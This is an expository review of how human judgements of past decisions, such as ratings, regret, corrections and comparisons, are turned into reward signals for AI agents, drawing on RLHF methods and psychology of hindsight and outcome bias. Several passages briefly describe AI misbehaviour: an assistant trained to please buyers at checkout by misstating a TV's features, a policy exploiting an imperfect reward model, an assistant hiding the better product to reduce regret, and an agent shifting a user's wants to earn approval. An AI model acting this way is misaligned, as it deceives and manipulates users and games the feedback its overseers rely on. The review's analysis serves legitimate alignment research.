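# Human judgements about past decisions as training signals for AI agents

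## What is judged, when, and how a judgement becomes a training signal

People judge past decisions when they say they regret a purchase, explain why a choice was right, or tell someone what they should have done instead. Researchers can use these judgements to train AI agents, which are programs that choose actions to carry out a task. A procedure converts each judgement into a number, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that its later behaviour would earn better numbers. Most of the methods come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, while most of the evidence about the judgements comes from psychology.

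Suppose a person wants an 8K television and asks a shop's AI assistant which one to buy. The assistant recommends a set and says it has 8K. The buyer gives the conversation five stars and orders the set. It arrives a week later and does not have 8K. The buyer then learns that the shop also sold an 8K set at the same price.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment close to this case in *RLHS*. They recruited 200 people online, gave each a requirement such as 8K resolution, and let them question a chatbot about products whose features they could not see. Participants decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether their purchase met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. For a chatbot trained on on-the-spot ratings, the average fell from 3.74 to 2.65, although its advice had not changed.

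### Four ways in which judgements differ

The television buyer could say any of the following.

| Judgement | Decision judged | Outcome known | Compared with | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Five stars", at the checkout | the assistant's advice | no | the service the buyer expected | rating |
| "One star", after delivery | the assistant's advice | for the set bought | what the assistant promised | rating |
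| "I wish I had bought the other one" | the buyer's purchase | for both sets | the other set | statement of regret |
| "You should have told me about the other one" | the assistant's advice | for both sets | advice the assistant did not give | correction |
| "Resolution was all I asked for" | the advice or the purchase | for both sets | the buyer's own requirement | reason |
| "The other assistant answered better" | the advice of two assistants | yes or no | each other | comparison |

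It matters whose decision the person judges, because the program in training may not have made it. A buyer may regret a purchase, but the assistant only chose what to say, and a buyer who ignored good advice could regret the purchase just as much. Someone therefore has to decide how much of the regret to attribute to the advice. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a translation step, which turns a raw measurement, such as a click or a sentence, into a target (the behaviour that the feedback is about) and a value for that target. This step is trivial for a star rating of one conversation, but with "I wish I had bought the other one", the designer has to infer both the target and the value.

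Foresight feedback is a judgement that a person gives before knowing the outcome, so it rests on a prediction. At the checkout, the buyer predicted that the set would have 8K, based on what the assistant they were rating had told them. Hindsight feedback is given after the judge has seen an outcome, which may be real or, as in the training method that Liang and colleagues propose, simulated. Even after delivery, the buyer knows how only one set turned out and can usually only imagine the other. A judgement about the option not taken is a counterfactual assessment, and much of it may be guesswork.

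Every judgement also has a point of comparison, even where the person names none. In the theories that Matarazzo, Abbamonte and colleagues (2021) review in *Regret and Other Emotions Related to Decision-Making*, disappointment comes from comparing an outcome with what the same choice had promised, and regret from comparing it with the option not chosen. A rating doesn't show what the person was comparing against. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) interprets a reward or punishment as a choice between what the robot did and what the person expected it to do. If that is right, three stars from someone used to terrible assistants mean something different from three stars from someone used to excellent ones. Asking people to compare two items fixes the baseline, which is one reason why *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and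 colleagues, 2023) sees benefits in comparisons over ratings, though it adds that each comparison conveys little information.

How much a designer must interpret an answer depends on its form. A rating or a comparison is already nearly a number. A correction provides an alternative, but not a measure of how much better it would have been. A justification consists of the reasons a person gives, after a choice, for that choice or for a verdict on it. Justifications may apply to many future cases, but they take the most work to turn into numbers.

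### States, actions and values

Reinforcement learning describes an agent's situation as a state $s$. In each state the agent takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to a new state. Its policy $\pi$ is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. For a chatbot, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) treats the user's prompt as the state and the whole response as the action. The return is the sum of all rewards, often with a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count less. The partial return is the sum within one stretch of behaviour.

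Three further quantities describe how good things are expected to be:

- The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the average return from state $s$ onwards if the agent follows policy $\pi$.
- The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the average return if the agent first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards.
- The advantage $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$ is how much better or worse action $a$ is than what $\pi$ would achieve on average from the same state.

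A star in place of $\pi$, as in $V^*$, stands for the best possible policy. Since no action can beat the best policy, $A^*$ is never above zero.

In the television example, the buyer is the agent. Liang and colleagues score a purchase at −1 if the product fails the requirement and 0 if the person buys nothing. A product that meets the requirement scores the lowest price at which the person could have met it, divided by the price paid, so the cheapest adequate set scores 1. Suppose the other set is the cheapest one with 8K. Then $V^* = 1$, the recommended set, which lacks 8K, has $Q^* = -1$, and the advantage of buying it is −2. Now suppose that no set in the shop has 8K. The buyer's best choice is to buy nothing, so $V^* = 0$ and the advantage is −1. The buyer gets the same television in both cases, but buying it was a worse mistake in the first because a set that met the requirement was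 available.

Designers have disagreed about which of these quantities a person's praise or blame expresses. Kaufmann and colleagues contrast two systems for learning from human rewards. TAMER treats the feedback as a sample of the optimal action value, while the later COACH treats it as a sample of the advantage over the agent's current policy. If COACH's assumption is right, a trainer's praise for the same good action should fade as the agent improves, because the action is no longer better than what the agent usually does. A system designed for constant praise would misinterpret that drop.

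### From comparisons to a trained model

The most common way to turn comparisons into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. It is a preference model, a formula for the probability that a person prefers one piece of behaviour to another. If the two pieces have scores $R_1$ and $R_2$, then

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

When the scores are equal, the probability is one half. When they differ by 2, as they do for the two televisions when one has 8K, the probability of picking the higher-scoring option is about 88%, so the model allows for people sometimes picking the worse option. Nobody observes the scores, so a neural network estimates them, and training adjusts the network to maximize the probability of the choices people made. The loss for one comparison is $-\log P$ of the observed choice, which is about 0.13 if the person picked the option the model gave 88%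 and about 2.13 if they picked the other.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Liu and colleagues point out that adding the same amount to every score would leave the fit unchanged. A buyer's preference for one assistant's answer over another's therefore doesn't show whether either answer was good.

The formula also leaves open what a score measures. Researchers usually assume that people compare partial returns, but *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people compare how far each piece of behaviour falls short of the best decisions.

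Jeon and colleagues extend the same logic to forms of feedback that do not look like comparisons. They treat each one as a choice $c$ from a set of options, some of which the person may never have seen listed:

$$P(c) \propto e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}$$

Here $\psi$ maps each option to the corresponding robot behaviour, and $\beta$ expresses how reliably the person picks the better option. Someone who switches a robot off has chosen "stop here" over whatever the robot was about to do. Returning a television would fit the scheme too, with "keep" and "return" as the options. The scheme's weakness is that the designer has to guess which options the person was choosing between, and a wrong guess gives wrong rewards.

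Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, puts these parts together. Liu and colleagues describe the standard procedure for language models in three stages. The model first learns to imitate good responses that people wrote. Evaluators, the people (or models standing in for people) whose judgements drive the training, then compare pairs of the model's responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. In the last stage the language model learns to produce responses $y$ to prompts $x$ that maximise

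$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term is the average score from the reward model. The second is a penalty, with strength $\tau$, for differing from the model produced by the first stage. Without this penalty, the policy may learn to produce responses that score well without being good, because the reward model is imperfect.

Two algorithms are common in this work. PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains the policy to earn more reward while limiting how much each update can change it. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, by making preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones.

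Neither algorithm can correct the judgements it is given, so if all the comparisons come from buyers at the checkout, the assistant is trained to please them at that point.

### Two senses of regret

"Regret" is both an emotion and a technical term, and the two can differ for the same decision. Human regret is the feeling or statement that one's choice was worse than an available alternative. It is "a comparison-based emotion of self-blame" in a definition that Matarazzo and colleagues describe as widely accepted. Formal regret is a number that measures how much less value a choice yields than the best one available. The statistician Leonard Savage disliked the term in 1954 because it seemed to him "charged with emotion", according to the historical notes in Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019). He also worried that readers would assume the person necessarily learns of the loss.

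Regret has more than one formal definition. Orabona introduces it with a game in which a player guesses a number in each round, then sees the true number and is scored by the squared error. The player's regret is their total squared error minus the total for the best single guess repeated in every round. That guess can be identified only once all the true numbers are known. Knox and colleagues define the regret of an action as $V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)$, the negative of the optimal advantage. Both terms are averages over possible outcomes, so this regret doesn't depend on luck.

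Suppose the shop also has a third television at the same price. Its listing does not give the resolution, and it has a one-in-five chance of being 8K. Its expected score is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6, so a buyer who chooses it over the set that is certain to be 8K has a formal regret of 1.6 in Knox and colleagues' sense. If it turns out to be 8K, the buyer is delighted, and regret measured against actual outcomes is zero. Knox and colleagues give the example of a lottery ticket, and suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on their training and how the question is presented in the interface.

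Felt regret and formal regret differ in other ways too. A buyer who never hears about the better set may feel no regret, although the formal regret of the purchase is 2. *Once bitten, twice shy*, a study of experienced regret, notes that people can also feel regret without seeing a better outcome, since imagining one is enough. In two experiments by Matarazzo and colleagues, with 336 participants each, people read about a character making a career decision. They attributed strong regret to a character whom circumstances had forced into the decision, even when it turned out well. If only one option was really available, formal regret would be zero, because nothing better was given up. These were judgements about imagined people, so they are weaker evidence about regret people actually feel. Still, a designer who enters "I regret it" into a formula as a measurement of $V^* - Q^*$ is making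 a substantial assumption.

### What the judge knows

Nearly all human feedback is about something already done. In nine of the eleven classes of feedback in Kaufmann and colleagues' survey, the person observes behaviour rather than helping to produce it. An evaluator who compares two chatbot responses, for example, is judging finished texts. Ordinary RLHF therefore already relies on looking back. Learning from judgements of past decisions differs from it by treating what the judge knows, and what the judge compares, as part of the data.

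Existing classifications cover some of this. Metz and colleagues propose nine dimensions of feedback, including whether it is relative or absolute and whether it concerns observed or hypothetical behaviour. Telling a robot that has dripped water on the carpet to walk around the carpet next time is feedback on hypothetical behaviour. The nine dimensions do not include whether the judge knows the outcome. Metz and colleagues treat the judge's knowledge only as background, within what they call the human feedback state, and note that current RLHF often fails to model such context.

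There is direct evidence that this omission matters. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes an evaluator comparing recordings of two drives to the same destination, a short one along a cliff edge and a long one well away from it. The short route is better for a car that will always drive perfectly and much worse for one that will sometimes slip. The right answer therefore depends on how well the car will drive after training, which the recordings do not show. In the paper's study with human participants, priming people to change their beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly changed the preferences they gave. Two evaluators who want the same thing and watch the same recordings could therefore give opposite answers. The standard formula has no term for belief, so a reward model trained on those answers would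 treat the disagreement as noise or as a difference in what the two people want.

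## How people judge past decisions, and what their regret reveals

A learning algorithm treats a person's verdict on a past decision as a measurement, and measurements contain errors. Suppose judge $i$ gives the rating

$$y_i = q + b + e_i$$

where $q$ is the quality of the decision given what the decision maker knew, $e_i$ is an error peculiar to that judge, and $b$ is an error that all the judges share. As the number of judges grows, their average rating approaches $q + b$. Hiring more judges therefore gets rid of $e_i$ and leaves $b$ untouched. Many of the errors that psychologists have found in judgements of past decisions are largely of the shared kind.

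### Judging with the outcome in view

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to think it was more predictable than it was. In Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 experiments, students in Israel read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Some of them also read a sentence stating which outcome had occurred, which was true for only one of the four outcomes. In all 24 comparisons, students who had read that an outcome occurred gave it a higher probability than students who had not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

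Fischhoff then asked 80 other students to answer as they would have done without knowing the outcome. The gap shrank only slightly, to 9.2 points. Another 94 students guessed how people who didn't know the outcome had answered, and those who knew an outcome still shifted their guesses towards it by 8.7 points. They were in a similar position to an evaluator who reads a transcript knowing the outcome and has to decide what the assistant should have foreseen.

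An effect of this size can reverse a label. Suppose an assistant recommends a cheap television that has a 10% chance of lacking 8K. The buyer values the cheap set at 1 if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't, and values a more expensive set that certainly has 8K at 0.7. The recommendation was right, because the cheap set's expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. Then the set arrives and lacks 8K. Fischhoff's student participants roughly doubled the odds of an outcome when they had read that it happened. A judge who does the same will put the original risk at about 18%, which lowers the cheap set's expected value to 0.64, below 0.7, and will mark the recommendation as a mistake. Judges who all know the set lacked 8K will tend to err in the same direction, so averaging their labels doesn't help.

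The size of the effect is less certain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public register of replications, lists one success and two failures. In the success, Chen and colleagues (2021) had 890 participants repeat the experiment in which people try to ignore the outcome, and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and an effect of only 0.12 when they pooled all the comparisons. The summary of the other failure, by Pinto (2024), is so similar that the two studies may share participants. But later researchers found the bias in many laboratory and real-world settings, which Fischhoff surveys in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025). The failures are probably better evidence about short historical vignettes than about the bias as a whole.

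The term "hindsight bias" also covers several effects. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, distinguish distorted memory of one's own prediction, beliefs about how objectively likely the event was, and beliefs about one's own ability to predict it. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants remembered their expectations as closer to the outcome than they had been, but rated the outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable after learning it than before. A designer who asks "was this foreseeable?" may therefore get a different error, even one in the opposite direction, from a designer who asks "what did you expect?"

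Warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, according to Fischhoff's review, but helping them reconstruct their earlier perspective might reduce it. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* offers some support for this. Participants who already knew the outcome gave it a probability of about 59% when first asked for a hindsight judgement. When later asked for a foresight judgement, they lowered their estimate to about 49%, a drop as large as the usual bias. Fischhoff's students answered only one of the two questions. Asking each evaluator both may therefore be worth the extra time, although a record of what people believed before the outcome would be safer than any reconstruction.

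Outcome bias is a separate error, the tendency to rate the quality of a decision by how it turned out rather than by what the decision maker knew. It can occur even when the judge has the probabilities right. To isolate it, Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, told participants the odds. In one case, a man with heart disease could have a bypass operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), 20 undergraduates rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died.

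In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. Participants rated the decision 1.78 on average when it ended in success and 0.68 when it ended in death. The gap was larger when the physician had decided (1.10 standard deviations) than when the patient had (0.77).

These people may not all have been making a mistake by their own standards. Baron and Hershey asked their last eight participants whether outcomes should count, and seven said no. Aiyer and colleagues asked all their participants, and only 44 leaned towards no. The average answer was above 4 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely yes". Many people apparently include the outcome in what they mean by "a good decision". But the 44 who leaned towards no showed the bias too, with averages of 1.71 after success and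 0.96 after failure, so getting evaluators to agree that outcomes shouldn't count will not be enough to remove the bias.

Baron and Hershey point out that a judge who doesn't know what the decision maker knew can reasonably treat a bad outcome as a sign of a bad decision. Evaluators of AI systems are often in this position, since they rarely know what information the system had or how confident it was. A judge who already has that information makes an error by still letting the outcome change the judgement.

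Training on labels with outcome bias rewards an agent for luck. Averaging can reduce the bias, but only if the ratings cover many outcomes as well as many judges. Suppose a thousand people rate the decision to operate on one man who died. If they rate like Aiyer and colleagues' participants, their average will approach 0.68. If they instead rate the same decision for a thousand patients, 8% of whom die, the average will approach 0.92 × 1.78 + 0.08 × 0.68, or about 1.69, which reflects the odds rather than one man's bad luck. This works for a shop assistant that gives the same advice thousands of times, but not for decisions that people make once or for disasters too rare to appear in the sample.

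Showing judges how the rejected option would have turned out does not remove the bias either. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, a man chose between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300, with the gamble settled by a fair roulette wheel. Participants rated his choice from −30 to 30. When he gambled, they rated the choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200, they rated it 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Across all the gambles in the experiment, the outcome of the rejected option changed ratings by about 5 points, half as much as the outcome of the chosen one. So a counterfactual assessment is also affected by luck in how the rejected option would have turned out.

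### When the decision maker is a machine

The participants in these experiments judged people. César Hidalgo and colleagues compared reactions to the same scenarios when a person acted and when a machine did, and concluded in *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021) that people tend to judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. If so, the shared error $b$ is larger for an AI agent than for a human adviser who gave identical advice. A reward model trained on judgements of both would learn a difference that comes from the judges rather than the advice, and averaging over judges would not remove it because they share the error. However, the scenarios were imagined, and people's attitudes to machines may have changed as they have become used to them.

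People judging past decisions can also blame the wrong AI system. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, had people play a naval game with two AI advisers. One recommended how many of five aircraft to use for defence, and the other how many to use for attack. Players decided once a minute for up to seven minutes and saw a final score at the end, so a bad result could come from any of several linked decisions. The timing of defence mattered most, and players did best when they sent defenders late and gradually, which the defence adviser did not recommend.

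After a bad game, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late, even when they didn't change their defence. After a good game, they mostly kept their timing. Parakh and Feigh interpret this as biased attribution, in which players corrected the part of their strategy that mattered less. The analysis included only 26 players, and nobody rated how much each adviser was to blame. The players may simply have become more cautious after losing.

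If the interpretation is right, feedback on a team of AI agents would often train the wrong agent. Adding more judges would not fix this, because players in this game tended to make the same change, so averaging their judgements would make a designer more confident in the wrong diagnosis. Averaging would help if each judge blamed an adviser at random, since those errors would cancel out. Feedback on individual steps would narrow down the possible causes, but people would have to judge each step before they knew what it led to.

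### Remembering a whole experience

People who rate a long interaction after it ends are rating their memory of it. In a 1993 experiment by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, 32 participants held one hand in painfully cold water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant but less so. When they had to repeat one of the trials, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one. The proposed explanation, called the peak-end rule, is that people remember an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its last, and give little weight to how long it lasted.

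This conflicts with the assumption that people compare partial returns. Suppose the discomfort is 8 in each of the first two half-minutes and 5 in the third. Total discomfort is 16 for the short trial and 21 for the long one, so the short trial is better by that measure. The average of peak and end is 8 for the short trial and 6.5 for the long one, which makes the long trial look better. A reward model that sums rewards over time can fit these choices only by giving the extra half-minute of discomfort a positive reward. An AI tutor trained with such a model might learn to add an easy exercise to the end of a bad lesson rather than improve the lesson.

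Two thirds of participants made the same choice, so a majority vote would have confirmed the error. Collecting ratings at several points during the interaction would avoid relying on a single memory, but it would interrupt the person.

### How regret changes with time

When people describe a regret, they say what they wish had been different, which a star rating doesn't show. The regrets they report depend on when someone asks. *The Temporal Pattern to the Experience of Regret* (Gilovich and Medvec, 1994) recounts a well-known scenario in which one investor loses $1,200 by switching shares and another misses out on the same amount by failing to switch. About 92% of respondents thought the one who switched would feel more regret. But when Gilovich and Medvec telephoned 60 adults and asked what they regretted more, looking back on their lives, 75% chose things they had not done. In interviews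 and questionnaires, 77 people described 213 regrets, and failures to act outnumbered actions by nearly two to one.

Gilovich and Medvec suggested that time explains the difference. They asked 32 people to recall their most regretted action and most regretted failure to act, from the past week and from their whole lives. For the past week, 53% regretted the action more, but for their whole lives, 84% regretted the failure to act more.

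Later studies have only partly replicated the pattern. Richardson and Gilovich (2023), in *A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets*, collected answers from 2,600 visitors to a Chicago museum. Among those who thought about the last few days, 58% were more troubled by an action than by a failure to act, compared with 51% of those who thought about their lives so far. The difference was in the expected direction but much smaller than in the original research, and failures to act no longer dominated in the long run. Richardson and Gilovich suspect that many visitors were young. Yeung and Feldman (2022) repeated four of the original studies. According to FORRT's *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret*, they found weaker support for the pattern in three and no support in the fourth, which covered regrets from the past week and from the whole life.

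How often people mention a regret also differs from how much it hurts. *What Makes for the Most Intense Regrets* (Towers and colleagues, 2016) found that people listed more failures to act, but that regrets about actions were slightly more intense. It found no sign that intensity shifted with time as the theory predicts. *Varieties of regret* (Gilovich, Medvec and Kahneman, 1998) found that regret about actions mostly evokes "hot" emotions such as anger, while regret about inaction is often wistful.

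What an AI agent learns from people's regrets could depend on how long it waits to ask about them. A shopping assistant that asks the next day may hear more about purchases and become cautious, while one that asks years later may hear more about things people never tried and start pushing users to try things. Averaging over judges who all answer after the same delay doesn't remove this bias, and averaging over different delays produces a compromise that may not reflect anyone's judgement.

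Regrets about inaction pose a further problem because they rest on an outcome nobody saw. Gilovich and Medvec describe a study in which Cornell students and alumni estimated how much an extra course would have hurt their grades, sleep and social life. The alumni, who had left about three and a half years earlier, expected less harm than the students did. Over time, people may forget why they hesitated, and the option they passed up looks better than it was. A label based on "I should have done it" would then overstate the value of acting in much the same way for everyone.

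### A bad outcome and a bad choice

Two buyers can feel the same amount of regret for different reasons. Decision justification theory, which Connolly and Zeelenberg (2002) set out in *Regret in decision making*, divides regret into two components. One comes from comparing the outcome with something better. The other is self-blame for having chosen badly. The theory is verbal, but a rough formula makes its consequence for training clear:

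$$G = w_o\,D + w_b\,B$$

Here $G$ is the regret a person reports, $D$ is how far the outcome fell short, $B$ is how unjustified the choice seems to them, and $w_o$ and $w_b$ are weights. A buyer who researched carefully and got a faulty set has a high $D$ and a low $B$. A buyer who ignored every warning and got a mediocre set has a low $D$ and a high $B$. If both report a regret of 6 out of 10, no algorithm can tell from that rating alone which of them decided badly, and collecting the same rating from more buyers would not help.

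Some evidence supports the division. Towers and colleagues found that people who thought their decision was better justified regretted it less intensely. An earlier dispute suggests that the wording of the question matters too. Connolly, Ordóñez and Coughlan (1997), in *Regret and Responsibility in the Evaluation of Decision Outcomes*, challenged the link between regret and responsibility with five experiments in which imaginary people got identical gains or losses, some through their own choice and some not. Zeelenberg and colleagues (1998) repeated the basic design and also found that responsibility made no difference to how happy these people seemed, but when they asked about regret directly, responsibility increased it. Disappointment appeared to be stronger when a computer had assigned the bad outcome.

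A designer who wants to improve decisions should therefore ask about the result and the choice separately, because answers about satisfaction mostly reflect the result. Even then, $B$ measures how justified a choice seems to the person who made it. Someone with a good excuse will report less self-blame than the decision deserves, and people sometimes give reasons for a choice they never made, an effect called choice blindness.

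### What a person wants and how well they pursue it

When we call these judgements biased, we assume that the person really wants something and that their judgements can misrepresent it. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has argued that we can't work out what people really want just by watching what they do, without making further assumptions.

Armstrong describes a person by a pair $(p, R)$. The reward $R$ is what the person wants, and the planner $p$ is how they turn wants into actions, including all their mistakes. Together these produce the person's policy, $p(R) = \pi$, and an observer sees only $\pi$. Suppose a buyer says they want 8K and then buys a TV without it. They may have wanted 8K and chosen badly, or they may not have wanted it and chosen well, since both pairs produce the same purchase.

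More purchases would not settle the matter. Let $-p$ be the planner that does whatever $p$ would do if its goal were reversed. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

so a perfectly rational person who wants $R$ behaves exactly like a perfectly anti-rational person who wants the opposite. A third pair also fits: someone who wants nothing and acts out $\pi$ by habit. Since these pairs predict the same behaviour, any observation $o$ is equally likely under each, and Bayes' rule leaves their relative probabilities where they started:

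$$\frac{P(p,R \mid o)}{P(p',R' \mid o)} = \frac{P(p,R)}{P(p',R')}$$

Preferring the simplest explanation may not rule out the anti-rational story. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that such absurd pairs can be about as simple as the simplest pair that fits the behaviour. Turning "rational, wants $R$" into "anti-rational, wants the opposite of $R$" takes few extra words. The true description of a human being, with all our particular biases, is likely to be much longer than either, so a preference for simplicity may favour the wrong answer.

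The standard methods avoid this problem by making an assumption. In Jeon and colleagues' formula, for instance, reversing the signs of both the reliability $\beta$ and the reward $r$ leaves every probability unchanged, so designers cannot infer the sign of $\beta$ from any set of comparisons. They assume it is positive, which seems reasonable.

Armstrong calls this a normative assumption, meaning one that separates pairs that can't be separated by behaviour alone. It can be applied as an extra update to the probabilities or as a change to the starting probabilities, and either way it is part of the definition of what the person wants. People make such assumptions about each other all the time. For example, nearly everyone agrees that when an irrelevant number sways someone's estimate, this is a bias and not something the person values.

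### Taking regret at its word

Armstrong proposes assuming that feelings and expressions of regret contain true information about reward. In his example, a person receives either a sword or an iPhone, with equal probability, and says "I'm happy with my gift" after the sword and "I'm unhappy with my gift" after the iPhone.

It may seem plain that they prefer the sword, but they might care about what they say for its own sake. In slightly condensed form, the person's reward has three parts:

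- $w$ is how much more they value the sword than the iPhone.
- $u_s$ is how much they value saying "happy" rather than "unhappy" after getting the sword.
- $u_i$ is the same quantity after getting the iPhone.

If the person is rational, their words show that $u_s > 0$ and $u_i < 0$. If they are anti-rational, the signs reverse. In both cases $w$ could be anything, because chance, not the person's behaviour, determined the gift. The regret assumption adds that $w > 0$, meaning that the person does value the sword more.

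The assumption doesn't show that the person is rational. An anti-rational person who wants the sword, and also wants to lie about it, would fail at lying and say the same words. Armstrong therefore lets the person influence which gift arrives. Someone who says they are happy with the sword looks rational if they tried to get it, and anti-rational if they tried to avoid it. An observer could still suppose that the person is rational about gifts and anti-rational about speech, or the other way round. But such mixed planners are more complicated, so a preference for simplicity eventually counts against them over many variations of the experiment. If people's efforts keep matching what they later say they wanted, the most likely explanation is that they are mostly rational.

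By the psychologists' definitions, the unhappy recipient of the iPhone is disappointed rather than regretful, because they didn't choose it. They have no decision to blame themselves for or excuse, so their complaint is mainly about the outcome and can reveal what they want. Most real regrets are harder to interpret because self-blame and excuses can be mixed in. Only 10 of the 213 regrets that Gilovich and Medvec collected concerned events outside the person's control.

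Armstrong himself endorses the proposal only with qualifications. People don't always mean what they say. For example, a person who has just unwrapped a present from a beloved but formal relative will say they are happy with it. People may also be talking about something else. An observer could trust regret only in suitable contexts, but someone would then have to describe those contexts. A complicated description would remove the advantage of simplicity and leave the observer again unable to tell complicated biases from actual values.

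He also warns that without other assumptions to balance this one, the agent will merely minimise regret. In the television shop, an assistant could reduce regret by hiding the better set.

Armstrong suggests asking people about regret itself, such as whether the regret they or someone else expressed in a particular situation was likely to be genuine. If the designer assumes that these answers are correct, the designer can gradually learn where regret is reliable. Armstrong also mentions looking for signs of genuine regret in the brain and body, which might help distinguish feeling regret from stating it.

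Asking people whether their verdicts were sincere should work well for detecting politeness, because people usually know when they were being polite. It will work less well for biases that people can't detect in themselves. Four of Baron and Hershey's participants said they had not taken outcomes into account, but all four had rated successes above failures. If asked, they would have honestly said that their verdicts were sincere.

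### Four causes of regret

Even sincere regret doesn't identify what went wrong. Dix and Kefalidou (2021), in *Regret from cognition to code*, describe regret as a mechanism for learning from mistakes, which draws attention to actions where a small change would have made a large difference. A simplified version of it cut the number of examples their machine-learning program needed by a factor of 3 to 10. They add that people feel regret even when they couldn't have known better. Recognising this usually doesn't make the feeling go away. An algorithm that learns from people's regret therefore needs to allow for what they couldn't have known when they made the decision.

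Suppose four buyers all say "I wish I hadn't bought that television".

| Cause | What happened | What to update |
|---|---|---|
| Bad luck | The set had 8K, but it was one of the 1% that break in the first month | Nothing about wants, and little or nothing about the decision |
| False belief | The buyer thought the set had 8K because the assistant said so | The buyer's information, and the assistant's advice |
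| A slip | The buyer meant to order the set next to it on the screen | The estimate of how reliably actions express wants |
| Changed wants | The buyer has since moved to a tiny flat and wants a smaller screen | The estimate of what the buyer wants from now on |

After bad luck, it is often right to make the same decision again. If the 1% failure rate was already known, one broken set adds no information about it. If the rate was unknown, the breakage is a reason to raise the estimate a little. An agent that treats the regret as evidence of a large error will abandon good advice every time the advice fails, and hindsight bias and outcome bias both make this more likely.

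When a buyer chooses a television because of a false belief about it, the purchase is misleading evidence of what they want. An algorithm that learns from choices and ignores beliefs would conclude that the buyer likes televisions without 8K, but the buyer's regret shows that they wanted 8K all along. The regret also suggests that whoever supplied the belief is at fault, so this is the case in which the assistant most clearly deserves the low rating. If the buyer misread an accurate description, the assistant might still learn to write a clearer one.

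Preference models include noise to account for slips. When a buyer reports that a purchase was a slip, the designer can discount it instead of averaging it in with the others. The designer can add a confirmation screen to prevent more slips, and doesn't need to revise the estimate of what the buyer wants.

Regret calls for a new estimate of the reward only when the person's wants have changed, and the new estimate should apply only from the time of the change. The old purchase was right for the buyer at the time, so marking it as an error would teach the agent that large screens were a bad choice for people in large flats. The reason the buyer's wants changed also matters, because an agent could change them itself and then be rewarded when the buyer approves.

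A designer could try to separate the causes with follow-up questions. Asked "Would you choose the same again, knowing only what you knew then?", a buyer should say yes after bad luck and no after a slip. A buyer who held a false belief should also say yes, but no if the question supplies the missing fact. "Was it right for you at the time?" identifies buyers whose wants have changed. The first question is weak because it asks buyers to ignore what they have learned since, which Fischhoff's students could not do. A log of what the assistant said, what the odds were and what the buyer expected would provide much of the answer without relying on memory, but someone has to record it before the television arrives.

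## Reading comparisons as judgements of regret

Evaluators who compare two clips of an agent's behaviour seldom mention regret when they pick one. Knox and colleagues propose that the choice is still a judgement of regret, because people tend to pick the clip in which the agent deviated less from optimal behaviour. If so, designers already have a great deal of data about formal regret, but they misinterpret those data when they fit rewards to them in the usual way.

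### Two models of one choice

A clip, or segment, $\sigma$ shows an agent that starts in state $s_0$, takes $n$ actions and ends in state $s_n$. Let $R(\sigma)$ be its partial return. The standard model uses partial returns as the scores in the Bradley–Terry formula, so the choice depends on $R(\sigma_1) - R(\sigma_2)$. The regret model keeps the formula but uses formal regret instead. Less regret is better, so the order reverses:

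$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[\mathrm{reg}(\sigma_2) - \mathrm{reg}(\sigma_1)]}}$$

Where every action has only one possible result, the formal regret of a segment is

$$\mathrm{reg}_d(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - [R(\sigma) + V^*(s_n)]$$

The first term is the most the agent could have collected from the start of the clip onwards. The bracket contains what it collected during the clip plus the most it can still collect afterwards. The difference is the value the agent lost during the clip.

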